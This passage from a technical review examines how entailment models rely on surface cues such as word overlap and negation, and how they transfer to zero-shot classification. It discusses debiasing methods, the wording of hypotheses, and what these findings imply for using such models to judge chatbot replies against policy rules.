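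McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, the most advanced of the four. All four were almost always right when word overlap suggested the right answer, but when it suggested the wrong one, their accuracy was mostly below 10 percent, far worse than guessing. BERT got none of the pairs right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, and 49 percent right when the hypothesis was the clause after "if". On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76 percent and linguists 97 percent. The crowd workers found HANS harder than ordinary entailment data, but unlike the models, they were about equally accurate whether overlap suggested the right answer or the wrong one.

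When McCoy and colleagues enlarged the training data by about 8 percent with 30,000 examples like those in HANS, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. Its earlier failures therefore probably came more from the training data than from the network. The improvement did not always extend to constructions missing from the added examples, though. In one experiment, the additions included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses but none that did. BERT then got 0 percent of the entailed passives right, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails anything.

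*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) tested a more basic ability, recognizing how individual words relate. It paired premises from SNLI's training set with copies that differed by one word or short phrase. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" paired with "The man is holding an electric guitar" is a contradiction, because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. People's estimated accuracy was 94.1 percent on these items, compared with 87.7 percent on SNLI's own. Three models trained on SNLI scored between 85 and 88 percent on SNLI's own items but between 52 and 66 percent on the new ones.

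ESIM, one of the three models, was right 98.5 percent of the time when the two words had appeared on opposite sides of at least 100 contradictions in training, but only 40.2 percent of the time when they never had. It seems to have learned which words contradict each other one pair at a time. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of how words relate, scored 83.5 percent. A policy judge would face an equivalent case if a rule named one drug and a reply discussed a different but similar one.

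Except for BERT, all these models come from before the pretrained transformers that most entailment models now use.

### Entailment without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used a cruder test on current models: they deleted all the nouns from the test items, or shuffled the words, and measured how much performance was left. Without nouns, the SNLI pair "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors" would become "Two are running through a" and "There are outdoors". A person who saw only the pair without nouns would have little information for judging entailment. The study covers eight large language models and several encoders fine-tuned on entailment data, the standard kind of entailment model.

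Since the systems started from different levels of accuracy, the study compares the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score on the altered ones, and $c$ is the score from guessing, 33.3 percent with three labels. An $R$ of 100 means that the change did no damage, and 0 means that the system fell to chance. RoBERTa, a common encoder, scored 87.8 percent on intact MNLI items and 72.8 percent without nouns:

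$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} \approx 72$$

So RoBERTa kept almost three quarters of what it had achieved beyond guessing, with no nouns in either text.

The study repeated the test on ANLI, whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. Such hypotheses lack many of the cues a model could otherwise use. The table gives $R$ without nouns for both datasets and for two sets of newly written items.

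| System | MNLI | ANLI | New items in MNLI's style | New items without its cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
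| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72 percent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Size hardly mattered, as the two OLMo models show. Shuffling the words produced a similar gap between MNLI and ANLI.

Deleting words also pushed the language models towards giving the same answer to every item. When nouns were deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87 percent of the MNLI items the same label. Where the models' scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest. Without the correction, DeepSeek's $R$ on MNLI would have been 22 instead of 49. A model's scores can thus still separate the cases fairly well even when it gives most of them the same label. A fixed threshold can also cause this problem in a policy judge.

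Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was the exception. It kept 43 percent on MNLI and 38 percent on ANLI, and it did better on intact ANLI items than on intact MNLI items. This might mean reasoning makes a model less dependent on cues. But the evidence comes from one model on 400 items per dataset, without the correction for a favored answer, and Grok behaved much like the others on the new items.

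### Shortcuts or memory?

MNLI has been on the internet for years, so language models may have memorized it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in several ways, including a search of the public training data for OLMo 2, an earlier version of the OLMo models. They found text from the premises of 21 percent of MNLI items and 72 percent of items in the first part of ANLI. If memorization helped, the models should have coped better with ANLI, but they did not. Within each dataset, the models also held up no better on items whose premises appeared in the training data than on the rest.

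Surface cues made a difference, at least for the three language models that did best on MNLI. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others. The advantage reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, as one would expect if the cues are words such as "not" and "never", which this removes. Models accessed through an API, such as GPT-4o, didn't show the pattern on MNLI, and memorization can't be ruled out for them.

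The best evidence comes from 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text that did not exist before September 2026, so no model had trained on them. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, following MNLI's instructions and examples for 168 items and instructions to avoid its best-known cues for 148. The remaining 52 items pair old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences. Negation words appeared in 39 percent of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the others. The researchers kept only items for which volunteers' labels matched the intended ones.

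All eight models kept more of their MNLI performance on new items in MNLI's style (50 to 75 percent) than on cue-free items (37 to 57 percent). If memorization explained their MNLI results, they should have had no such advantage on new items. When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed for all seven models tested. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that shortcuts, not memorization, explain the results. But the new set is small, and most items had a single annotator. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which may account for some of the difference.

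These results depend on the benchmark as well as the model. OLMo 3 32B kept 70 percent on MNLI and 19 percent on ANLI because the datasets differ in how much of the answer remains in words other than nouns. A high $R$ means that many test items can be solved without the nouns, not that the model ignores nouns when they are present. Likewise, a high score on intact MNLI items doesn't show whether a model draws the inference or spots the cue, because either can give the right answer.

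A model can also answer correctly without the premise if it has already learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the evidence from yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and five models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance. The wording of the questions offered almost no clues, so the models were probably using biology learned in training. A policy judge could similarly reach verdicts without using the policy if it had learned roughly what companies tend to forbid.

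### Changing the surface while keeping the answer

Deleting nouns leaves text that nobody would write, so a fairer test rewords an item in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. In *MERGE* (2025), Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze replaced a word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis with the same new word in each. For example, if a yellow dog is running in a field, then a yellow dog is running outdoors. The inference still holds with "teenage" in place of "yellow", because it doesn't depend on the dog's color or age. Other language models proposed the replacements, and a filter kept only those at least as probable in context as the original word.

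On average, the entailment models were about as accurate on the variants as on the originals. Zgreabăn and colleagues also measured consistency by counting an original item as solved only if the model got at least a certain share of its variants right. They then found the share at which this score matched the model's ordinary accuracy. That share was around 50 percent for most models, and the highest was 58 percent. Scores fell when a larger share was required. The models had more trouble with changed verbs than with changed nouns or adjectives.

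This looks worse than it is, because when a model had classified the original correctly, it also got 97 percent of the variants right. Requiring perfect consistency is a severe test even at that accuracy. If each of 20 variants had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, all 20 would be right only 54 percent of the time. Some variants are also odd, like the teenage dog. Still, a word in a reply that is irrelevant to a rule can change the verdict on that rule. MERGE also leaves the cues in the hypotheses largely intact, so lost shortcuts can't explain most of the inconsistency.

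Entailment models also make errors on the informal language that real users write. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) rewrote SNLI items by substituting slang ("gonna" for "going to"), replacing words with emoji, or adding a filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the end of the hypothesis. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
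|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 89.1 | 88.0 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1 | 92.8 | 85.1 | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.9 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 81.6 |

Slang made almost no difference. Fillers such as "deadass" are the clearest evidence of a surface effect, since they add nothing to the meaning. In one item, the premise describes boys from two teams playing football in protective gear, and the hypothesis is "boys play football deadass". Adding the last word changed the answer of ELECTRA, a small encoder, from entailment to contradiction. On MNLI, fillers lowered ELECTRA's score by 6 points, while emoji lowered it by less than 1.

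The emoji result has a more mechanical cause. ELECTRA's vocabulary contains no emoji, so the software replaces each one with a placeholder for unknown text before the text reaches the network. Part of the drop also comes from the rewriting rather than the model, because one emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy", and some of the meaning is lost.

Both problems have simple remedies. Converting emoji back to words and training on informal examples brought ELECTRA to 88.9 percent on text with all three changes, almost its original score. The fillers may also matter less for a policy judge than the table suggests, because Aluguvelly added them only to the hypothesis. In framing (a), the developer writes the hypothesis, and the user's slang appears in the premise, which describes the behavior.

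### Implied meaning

A model can also miss meaning that depends on how something is phrased. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests something less usual, such as jumping in front of it. Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, wrote 188 pairs on this pattern. For a premise such as "The chef caused the butter to melt", they count the hypothesis that the chef did it in an unusual or indirect way as entailment, and the hypothesis that the chef did it in a normal, direct way as a contradiction.

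Three entailment models trained on MNLI almost always answered "neutral", with DeBERTa doing so on 100 percent of the pairs, BART on 97.8 percent and RoBERTa on 89.4 percent. Google's language model Gemini Flash-Lite also scored 0 percent when asked for a label directly, and 21.8 percent when asked to reason about what the speaker implied. It scored 100 percent once the prompt explained the linguistic principle and gave the example of Larry and the car.

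"Neutral" may not be a mistake here. Melting butter doesn't strictly entail anything about how the chef did it, and under the stricter annotation guidelines a plausible but unstated detail is neutral. The expected labels come from a linguistic theory, not from people judging these pairs. In the earlier experiments behind the theory, people who saw a direct cause chose the shorter phrasing only about 58 percent of the time. So the test shows that entailment models stay close to the literal wording, which is different from relying on shortcuts. This could still be a problem for a policy judge, because if a rule forbids hinting at something and the judge treats "neutral" as compliant, every hint will pass.

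### Evidence that models also use meaning

Most of these tests show what a model does after researchers have removed or disguised some of the information. A model that guesses from surface cues under those conditions may still use the meaning when the text is intact. High accuracy on intact items is also evidence that a model tracks meaning, provided that the cues can't account for it.

There is evidence that language models track meaning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight models on new items that had no negation in the contradictions and few other known cues. With all the words left in, the models scored between 93 and 98 percent. The items were easier than MNLI, but with so few cues available, the models must have got most of the answers from the meaning.

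That study didn't run encoders on the new items. The closest equivalent for encoders is an older study, *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). *HypoNLI* searched the training hypotheses for words and phrases that usually go with one label. It then collected two groups of test items, one in which every such phrase pointed to the right label and one in which every such phrase pointed to a wrong label. Trained on MNLI, an older model called InferSent got 92.7 percent of the first group right and 54.4 percent of the second. RoBERTa got 96.5 and 81.4 percent.

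A model that followed the phrases would have got every item in the second group wrong, because the cues there are misleading. RoBERTa got about four in five of these right, so it was mostly using something else. But its error rate was still 18.6 percent when the cues were misleading, compared with 3.5 percent when they were helpful. MNLI also has far fewer misleading items than helpful ones. The test set behind these figures has 371 misleading items and 1,085 helpful ones, which gives RoBERTa a score of 92.7 percent on the two groups together. With the proportions reversed, the same model would score 85.2 percent. Nobody knows the right proportions for a new company policy, so a benchmark score is an unreliable guide to how the model will do on one.

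Current entailment models most plausibly use both meaning and surface cues. They rely on meaning in clear cases and more on cues when the meaning is hard to work out, for example because the text is garbled or the construction is unfamiliar. If so, shortcuts are less damaging than the 2018 results suggested, but the errors they cause are tied to particular phrasings and will recur whenever those phrasings do.

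### What the cues would do to a compliance verdict

None of these studies tested compliance verdicts, but their results suggest which errors to expect. To check the rule against stating a drug dose, a model could be given the hypothesis "The reply states a drug dose". If a chatbot refuses with "I'd rather leave the dose of this drug to your pharmacist", the refusal shares the words "drug" and "dose" with the hypothesis. That overlap would make the model more likely to predict entailment and wrongly flag the refusal. The reply "Most adults take 20 mg once a day" breaks the rule but shares no important word with the hypothesis, so overlap would not help the model catch it.

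An entailment model is probably less likely to misjudge a refusal that contains "not" or "can't", but for a bad reason. McCoy and colleagues point out that in about half of the MNLI examples where overlap gives the wrong answer, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation. It would then correctly pass "I can't tell you the dose of this drug", but it would also pass "Don't worry, most adults take 20 mg", which is a violation.

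Conditional clauses are another risk. Suppose a judge is checking the dose rule's exception for prescribed drugs, and the user has written, "If my doctor prescribed this, how much would I take?" The user hasn't said that a doctor prescribed the drug, but the words "my doctor prescribed this" appear after "if". BERT got this kind of clause wrong about half the time. A judge that made the same mistake would apply the exception and allow the dose.

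Rules phrased with "never" cause problems in both framings. A developer might turn "Never state a dose" into the hypothesis "The reply never states a dose" and treat contradiction as a violation. According to Liu and colleagues, 79.0 percent of the hypotheses containing "never" in MNLI's training data are contradictions, so the word itself would bias the model towards marking compliant replies as violations. The figure for "refused" is 80.5 percent, so a check that reads "The reply refused the request" would tend to miss refusals. In framing (b), the rule and its negation are in the premise instead. "Never state a dose" might then appear to contradict "The chatbot may list a drug's side effects", even though the rule doesn't mention side effects.

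Developers can avoid some errors with negation by writing the statement without one, as "The reply states a dose", and reversing the result in code. They can also run both versions on the same replies, which reveals some errors without labeled data. If a model labels both "The reply states a dose" and "The reply never states a dose" as contradictions of the same reply, at least one verdict is wrong.

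## Does skill at entailment carry over to rules the model has never seen?

An entailment model can apply a new rule without any labeled replies for it, because the rule is just another hypothesis to the model. But the model returns a score for any hypothesis, and a good result on an entailment benchmark is weak evidence that its scores for a new rule are right.

Most of the research on this uses topics, emotions and hate speech, so it bears on company policies only indirectly.

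### Turning a label into a hypothesis

Classifiers normally treat labels as numbers and ignore what the words mean. One that sorts posts into "sports" and "health" learns them only as class 1 and class 2. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* instead writes each label into a sentence. The text is the premise, and the label completes a template, such as "this text is about ..." for topics or "the people there need ..." for reports from disaster areas. If a report entails "the people there need shelter", it gets the label "shelter". The model needs no labeled shelter reports, because it has already learned the word's meaning and how to judge entailment from other data.

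The hypothesis "The reply states a drug dose" does the same job for a policy rule.

The same study compared accuracy on labels with and without training examples. The researchers trained BERT on five of the ten topics from a Yahoo question-and-answer site, with 130,000 examples of each, and tested it on all ten. Then they swapped the two halves, so that each topic was included in training in one run and left out in the other. They trained one version of BERT only on the topics, and first trained another on the entailment dataset MNLI. The table shows accuracy in percent.

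| Training before the topics | First five topics, familiar | First five topics, new | Other five topics, familiar | Other five topics, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 34.9 | 80.6 | 44.3 |
| MNLI | 70.9 | 45.3 | 77.3 | 52.1 |

Without examples of a topic, accuracy was about 37 points lower for the plain version and about 25 points lower for the version trained on entailment. So skill at entailment carried over to new labels and reduced the loss by about a third. With no examples of any topic, the MNLI model got 37.9 percent right, barely better than the 35.7 percent from comparing averaged word vectors.

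### Equal scores, different behavior

*Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2021) examined how stable this transfer is. They trained BERT on MNLI with different random seeds and slightly different settings, and kept five models with nearly the same accuracy at telling entailment from everything else on MNLI. They then tested the five on classification tasks for which the models had seen no examples.

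| Test | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.0 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Yahoo (10 topics) | 26.9 | 39.0 | 50.2 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 50.0 | 63.7 | 77.7 |
| Snips (7 kinds of voice command) | 68.4 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 66.1 | 68.6 | 70.9 |

On the Yahoo topics, the best model was almost twice as accurate as the worst, although MNLI had given no hint of a difference.

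Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. Training can produce many different models that do equally well on MNLI, and chance factors such as the random seed determine which one results. These models can then behave differently on inputs unlike those in MNLI, such as a forum question paired with "It is related with sports" or a chatbot's reply paired with a statement about doses. Of two entailment models with the same published accuracy, one might catch most stated doses and the other miss half. A policy team would need labeled replies to tell them apart.

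The labeled replies may not have to be about the new rule. Ma and colleagues also used labeled examples of some topics to decide which version of each model to keep, then tested the models on the remaining topics. The gap between the best and worst of five models was 7.5 points on Yahoo and 7.8 on AG News. These tests had fewer topics to choose from, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but the drop is large. A company with labeled replies for its older rules could use them in the same way to choose a model for new ones.

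Ma and colleagues also tried BERT without any entailment training. BERT's original training included next sentence prediction, in which it judged whether one sentence followed another in a real document. Ma and colleagues put the hypothesis first and the text second, then picked the label whose hypothesis the text seemed most likely to follow. This was more accurate than their best MNLI model on Yahoo (53.1 percent against 49.1), film reviews (79.7 against 67.5) and voice commands (81.3 against 77.6), and about equal on AG News. Much of what looks like entailment on these tasks may therefore be detection of whether two texts belong together.

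Another of their results favors entailment training for a policy judge. Often none of the listed needs applies to a disaster report. BERT without entailment training still assigned six to eight needs to the average report, while the models trained on MNLI and on RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, assigned about one, which was close to the correct number. Similarly, most replies a policy judge sees break no rule. A judge that only detected whether a reply and a rule were on related subjects would flag nearly every conversation about medicines.

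Ma and colleagues also shuffled the words of each input. The MNLI model's accuracy rose by 1.6 points on Yahoo and 2.7 on AG News, and fell by 6.4 on film reviews. Ma and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shallow word patterns. But a text's topic usually survives shuffling, so a model that does well on shuffled text may be using legitimate evidence. Shuffling also changed 45 percent of the MNLI model's answers on Yahoo, even though accuracy moved by only 1.6 points. Shuffling would be a better test for a rule such as "do not contradict the user's doctor", where it matters who said what.

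Some errors are easier to interpret. A model trained on FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence, did not classify "rate current essay a zero" as a request to rate a book, but did when "zero" was changed to "one". In FEVER's training data, "zero" appears in 407 refuted claims and 122 supported ones. Associating "zero" with refutation is a shortcut of the kind found in MNLI.

The MNLI model made a different error because it was too strict for the task. Given a request for a reservation "somewhere nearby for a party of 4", it put the probability of "I want to book a restaurant" at 0.012, but this rose to 0.918 when "place" replaced "restaurant". The user never mentioned a restaurant, so the low score was correct for entailment even though the user wanted a restaurant. A model could miss a violation of a rule against "medical advice" in the same way if a reply gives advice that is medical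 only by implication.

### Training a model to avoid shortcuts

If shortcuts are part of the problem, training against them might help. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) proposes first training a simple model that can use only the shortcut, for example one that sees only how many words the two texts share. The method then trains the main model so that learning the same shortcut does little to reduce the training loss.

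Reweighting is the simpler version. If the shortcut model gives the correct label a probability of $b_y$, the example gets a weight of $1 - b_y$ in the main model's training. Examples that the shortcut gets wrong therefore count much more than those it solves.

The other version is the product of experts. During training, the two models answer together. For each label $k$, the software multiplies the main model's probability $p_k$ by the shortcut model's probability $b_k$, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

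$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

Suppose that a hypothesis contains "nobody", and that the shortcut model has learned to associate the word with contradiction (invented numbers):

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model, $b$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main model, $p$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Combined, $\hat{p}$ | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

The more wrong the combined answer is, the more training corrects the main model. If the correct label is contradiction, the combined answer is already mostly right, so the correction is small, even though the main model alone would have been wrong. The correction is large when the correct label is entailment, because the combined answer is then badly wrong. The main model therefore learns mostly from cases where "nobody" is misleading. After training, the developer discards the shortcut model and uses the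 main model alone.

With a word-overlap model as the shortcut model, reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test where word overlap is misleading, from 62.4 to 69.2 percent, and the product of experts raised it to 67.9 percent. Both methods lowered accuracy on MNLI by about a percentage point or less. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs, so the difference between the two methods may be noise.

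They also found that the product can go wrong if the main model can detect when a shortcut is unreliable, because it may then learn to cancel out the shortcut model's contribution. When the main model is then used alone, it is biased against the label that the shortcut suggests. In an experiment with an artificial cue, it gave that label an average probability of 22.5 percent when the cue was uninformative, instead of the correct 33 percent.

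Both versions require the developer to know the shortcut in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) relaxes this requirement by first training a weak model on the ordinary data, which learns whatever shortcuts it finds. The main model is then trained with its predicted probabilities multiplied by the weak model's.

### Recent results on debiasing

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports a small effect with almost no loss of accuracy. ELECTRA, a small encoder, gave the same answer as a hypothesis-only model on 45.0 percent of items, down from 49.85 percent, while its accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3 to 89.1 percent.

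This result warrants caution because the published formula, despite the paper's title, is a form of reweighting that gives less weight to every example on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, including those it gets wrong. Clark and colleagues gave such exceptions more weight, since training on them makes a model rely less on the cue.

The paper also gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7 percent in some places and 45.8 percent in another. Only the lower figure fits the paper's other figures. If one model gets 57.7 percent of the items right and another gets 89.1 percent right, both must be right on at least 46.8 percent, so they can't agree on only 45.0 percent. But 45.8 percent is low for SNLI, since the same kind of model reached 61.6 percent from hypotheses alone in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*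 (2025). The model in the product-of-experts paper probably missed many of the cues, so agreement with it is a poor measure of how much a model relies on them.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts. A language model proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, and statistical tests keep those that predict a label in the training data. Because the classifier may not use all of these patterns, another language model rewrites examples to remove each pattern while keeping the relation between the two texts. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern. On MNLI, this confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which didn't react to patterns that BERT relied on to predict contradiction. Retraining the last layer on data balanced for the confirmed patterns raised accuracy on HANS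 by up to 12.58 points.

Removing one shortcut can also make a model worse on some inputs. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why with a simplified linear model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real evidence adds 2 points towards the correct answer. Word overlap shifts the total by 3 and negation by 2, up when the cue helps and down when it misleads. On an item where overlap misleads and negation helps, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the model is right. If training removes the model's reliance on negation, the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the model is wrong. The worst case, where both cues mislead, still improves from −3 to −1. Alavi found the same pattern in image classifiers. After debiasing, a policy team might therefore see new errors on rules the judge used to handle well, even if the judge is more robust overall.

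Ma and colleagues directly tested whether debiasing helps with labels that a model has never seen, which the evidence above does not show. They applied reweighting, the product of experts and data augmentation to BERT. Data augmentation adds training examples with rearranged sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for emotions and disaster needs, where it gives F1 averaged over the labels.

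| Training on MNLI | HANS | Yahoo | AG News | Film reviews | Voice commands | Emotions | Disaster needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.0 | 49.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 19.9 | 14.5 |
| Data augmentation | 67.3 | 47.3 | 74.3 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Reweighting | 64.5 | 43.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 | 71.6 | 21.8 | 23.5 |
| Product of experts | 65.4 | 48.5 | 75.6 | 69.8 | 72.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |

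All three methods helped on HANS, but none helped across the classification tasks. Ma and colleagues call the results generally negative and dismiss the gains on emotions and disaster needs because the scores were so low to begin with.

Their comparison puts debiasing at a disadvantage, because the standard model in the first row is the best of their runs. It scored 49.1 percent on Yahoo, ten points above the average of the five models trained in the standard way, and all three debiased models also beat that average. Scores vary so much between runs that one model per method can't settle whether debiasing helps on new labels. The results do show that a better score on HANS doesn't guarantee better performance on them. Even within HANS, data augmentation mostly fixed one kind of error. On hypotheses that don't follow from the premise, accuracy rose from 2.7 to 86.8 percent when they reused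 the premise's words in a different order, but only from 1.6 to 23.7 percent when they copied a continuous stretch of it.

### A broader test of current models

The models in these experiments are versions of BERT from 2018. Aarab's benchmark BTZSC, from March 2026, tests 38 models on 22 English datasets. As far as public documentation shows, none of these models were trained on labeled examples from the benchmark's tasks. The table gives macro F1 for the best model of each type.

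| Type | Best model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment cross-encoder | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Embedding model | GTE-large | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Language model (up to 12 billion parameters) | Mistral-Nemo | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

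Embedding models are bi-encoders, which process the text and the label separately. Rerankers come from search engines, where they score how relevant a document is to a query. Here the text served as the query and the label descriptions as the documents. The best reranker has 8 billion parameters, compared with roughly 300 million for a typical entailment cross-encoder, so size explains part of its lead. But a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.61, which is also slightly higher than every entailment model. Training on relevance seems to be at least as useful for these tasks as training on entailment.

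Entailment models have improved, however. Models that Aarab trained on five entailment datasets scored about 6 points higher on average than older public models such as Facebook's bart-large-mnli. The five include ANLI, but Aarab left out SNLI because of concerns about its quality and biased labels. Large versions scored about 3.5 points higher than small ones.

Within this family, models that did better on entailment benchmarks also did better on BTZSC, and the relationship was almost linear. Aarab's entailment models differ in design, size and training data, and a change that improves one skill often improves the other. Ma and colleagues' findings don't contradict this, because their five models had the same design and training data, and entailment scores too close together to predict anything. A developer can therefore use entailment scores to help choose between types of model, but not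 to establish that a particular copy is reliable.

Aarab also tested encoders without entailment training, which scored between 0.27 and 0.30. Ma and colleagues had found BERT competitive without such training, but they used its next sentence prediction. Aarab instead compared the vectors for the text and the label, which these encoders had not been trained to make comparable.

None of the 22 tasks involves judging policy compliance. The closest are datasets of Wikipedia comments labeled for insults, threats and obscenity, and those labels are familiar words rather than a company's own definitions. The tasks also only require the entailment models to choose between labels. A model picks the label with the highest entailment score, so it can be right even if all its scores are far too low or too high. A judge checking a single rule has no other label to compare with, so its score has to fall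 on the correct side of a threshold.

### The wording of the hypothesis

An entailment model's accuracy can depend heavily on which sentence, or hypothesis, is chosen to represent each label, even when many sentences seem equally good. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* replaced label names with dictionary definitions, so "sports" became "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". On the Yahoo topics, accuracy fell from 43.4 to 17.2 percent for the model trained on MNLI and from 44.9 to 14.5 percent for the one trained on RTE. Policies often define their terms, and pasting such a definition into the hypothesis might make the judge less accurate. The loss might be smaller, though, because policy definitions are usually more concrete than these.

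Small changes in a hypothesis's wording can also affect accuracy. On film reviews, Ma and colleagues' MNLI model was 67.5 percent accurate with the hypotheses "The movie is great" and "The movie is terrible", and 75.8 percent accurate when "good" and "bad" replaced "great" and "terrible". It did best, at 78.3 percent, with "The person feels good" and "The person feels bad", which don't mention the film.

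*Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher and Schneider, 2022) studied the effect of wording on a task closer to policy enforcement. The researchers tested bart-large-mnli with more than two dozen ways of saying that a text is hateful, using HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts designed to expose the errors of hate speech detectors. They discarded the neutral score and counted a text as hate speech if entailment scored at least as high as contradiction.

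| Hypothesis | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| That contains hate speech. | 79.4 |
| That text is hateful. | 77.2 |
| Hateful. | 71.8 |
| This text is hate speech. | 69.5 |
| That is hateful. | 66.6 |
| That example is hate speech. | 66.6 |

Adding the word "text" to "That is hateful" raised accuracy by more than 10 points. The worst wordings were less accurate than flagging every text as hateful, which would have been right 68.8 percent of the time. The best wording beat Google's commercial system, Perspective, which scored 76.6 percent. But Goldzycher and Schneider used HateCheck's labels to find that wording, and a team with a new rule would not have such labels.

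Even with the best wording, the model flagged every text that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. It correctly classified only 7.7 percent of texts that abused an individual for reasons unrelated to a protected group, which HateCheck does not count as hate speech. In both cases the text is hostile or contains hateful words, and the model failed to apply the part of the definition that excludes it.

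To repair the first error, Goldzycher and Schneider used a program to replace the quoted words with "[X]". The model then checks whether the quotation contains hate speech and whether the rest of the text entails "This text supports [X]." The system flags the text only if both checks find entailment. Accuracy on these texts rose from 0 to 100 percent.

The repair is fragile. The model got the author's attitude wrong every time when the second hypothesis was "That example is for [X]". It still made errors on most texts that condemned hate speech without using quotation marks. The system would also miss a hateful comment surrounding a harmless quotation. Having the model check the words outside the quotation as well eliminated the improvement, probably because people who condemn hate speech use strong language themselves. The repair did not change the results on ETHOS, a set of 997 real comments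 from YouTube and Reddit.

To avoid labeling abuse of individuals as hate speech, the system also tested each text against hypotheses such as "This text is about women" and "This text is about Muslims", one for each protected group. If the model accepted none of them, the system overruled the hate speech verdict. This raised accuracy on abuse of individuals from 7.7 to 78.5 percent. It also made the system miss more hate speech that used slurs, apparently because the model didn't always recognize which group a slur referred to.

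With two further checks, for reclaimed slurs and for comparisons of people with animals, overall accuracy on HateCheck rose from 79.4 to 87.3 percent. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers designed the checks around the errors they saw on HateCheck. But accuracy rose even more on ETHOS, from 69.6 to 79.6 percent, close to the 80.0 percent of a BERT model trained on ETHOS. Almost all of this gain came from the check for protected groups, which on ETHOS covered characteristics such as race and religion. Extra hypotheses can therefore make up for a lot of missing training data when they test for a condition that is part of the definition.

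### The same sentence with a different verb

*Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning* (Ghilene, Niaouri and colleagues, 2024) varied only the verb in the template "this text contains ... speech", where the gap holds a label such as "hate", "offensive" or "neutral". It tested 19 verbs with four entailment models on 12 datasets of online posts. The table shows the average F1, in percent, for some of the verbs.

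| Verb | RoBERTa | BART | mDeBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 45.7 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 40.9 |
| has | 41.1 | 32.5 | 12.9 | 39.3 |
| expresses | 44.5 | 35.7 | 37.3 | 32.9 |
| questions | 32.6 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 28.6 |
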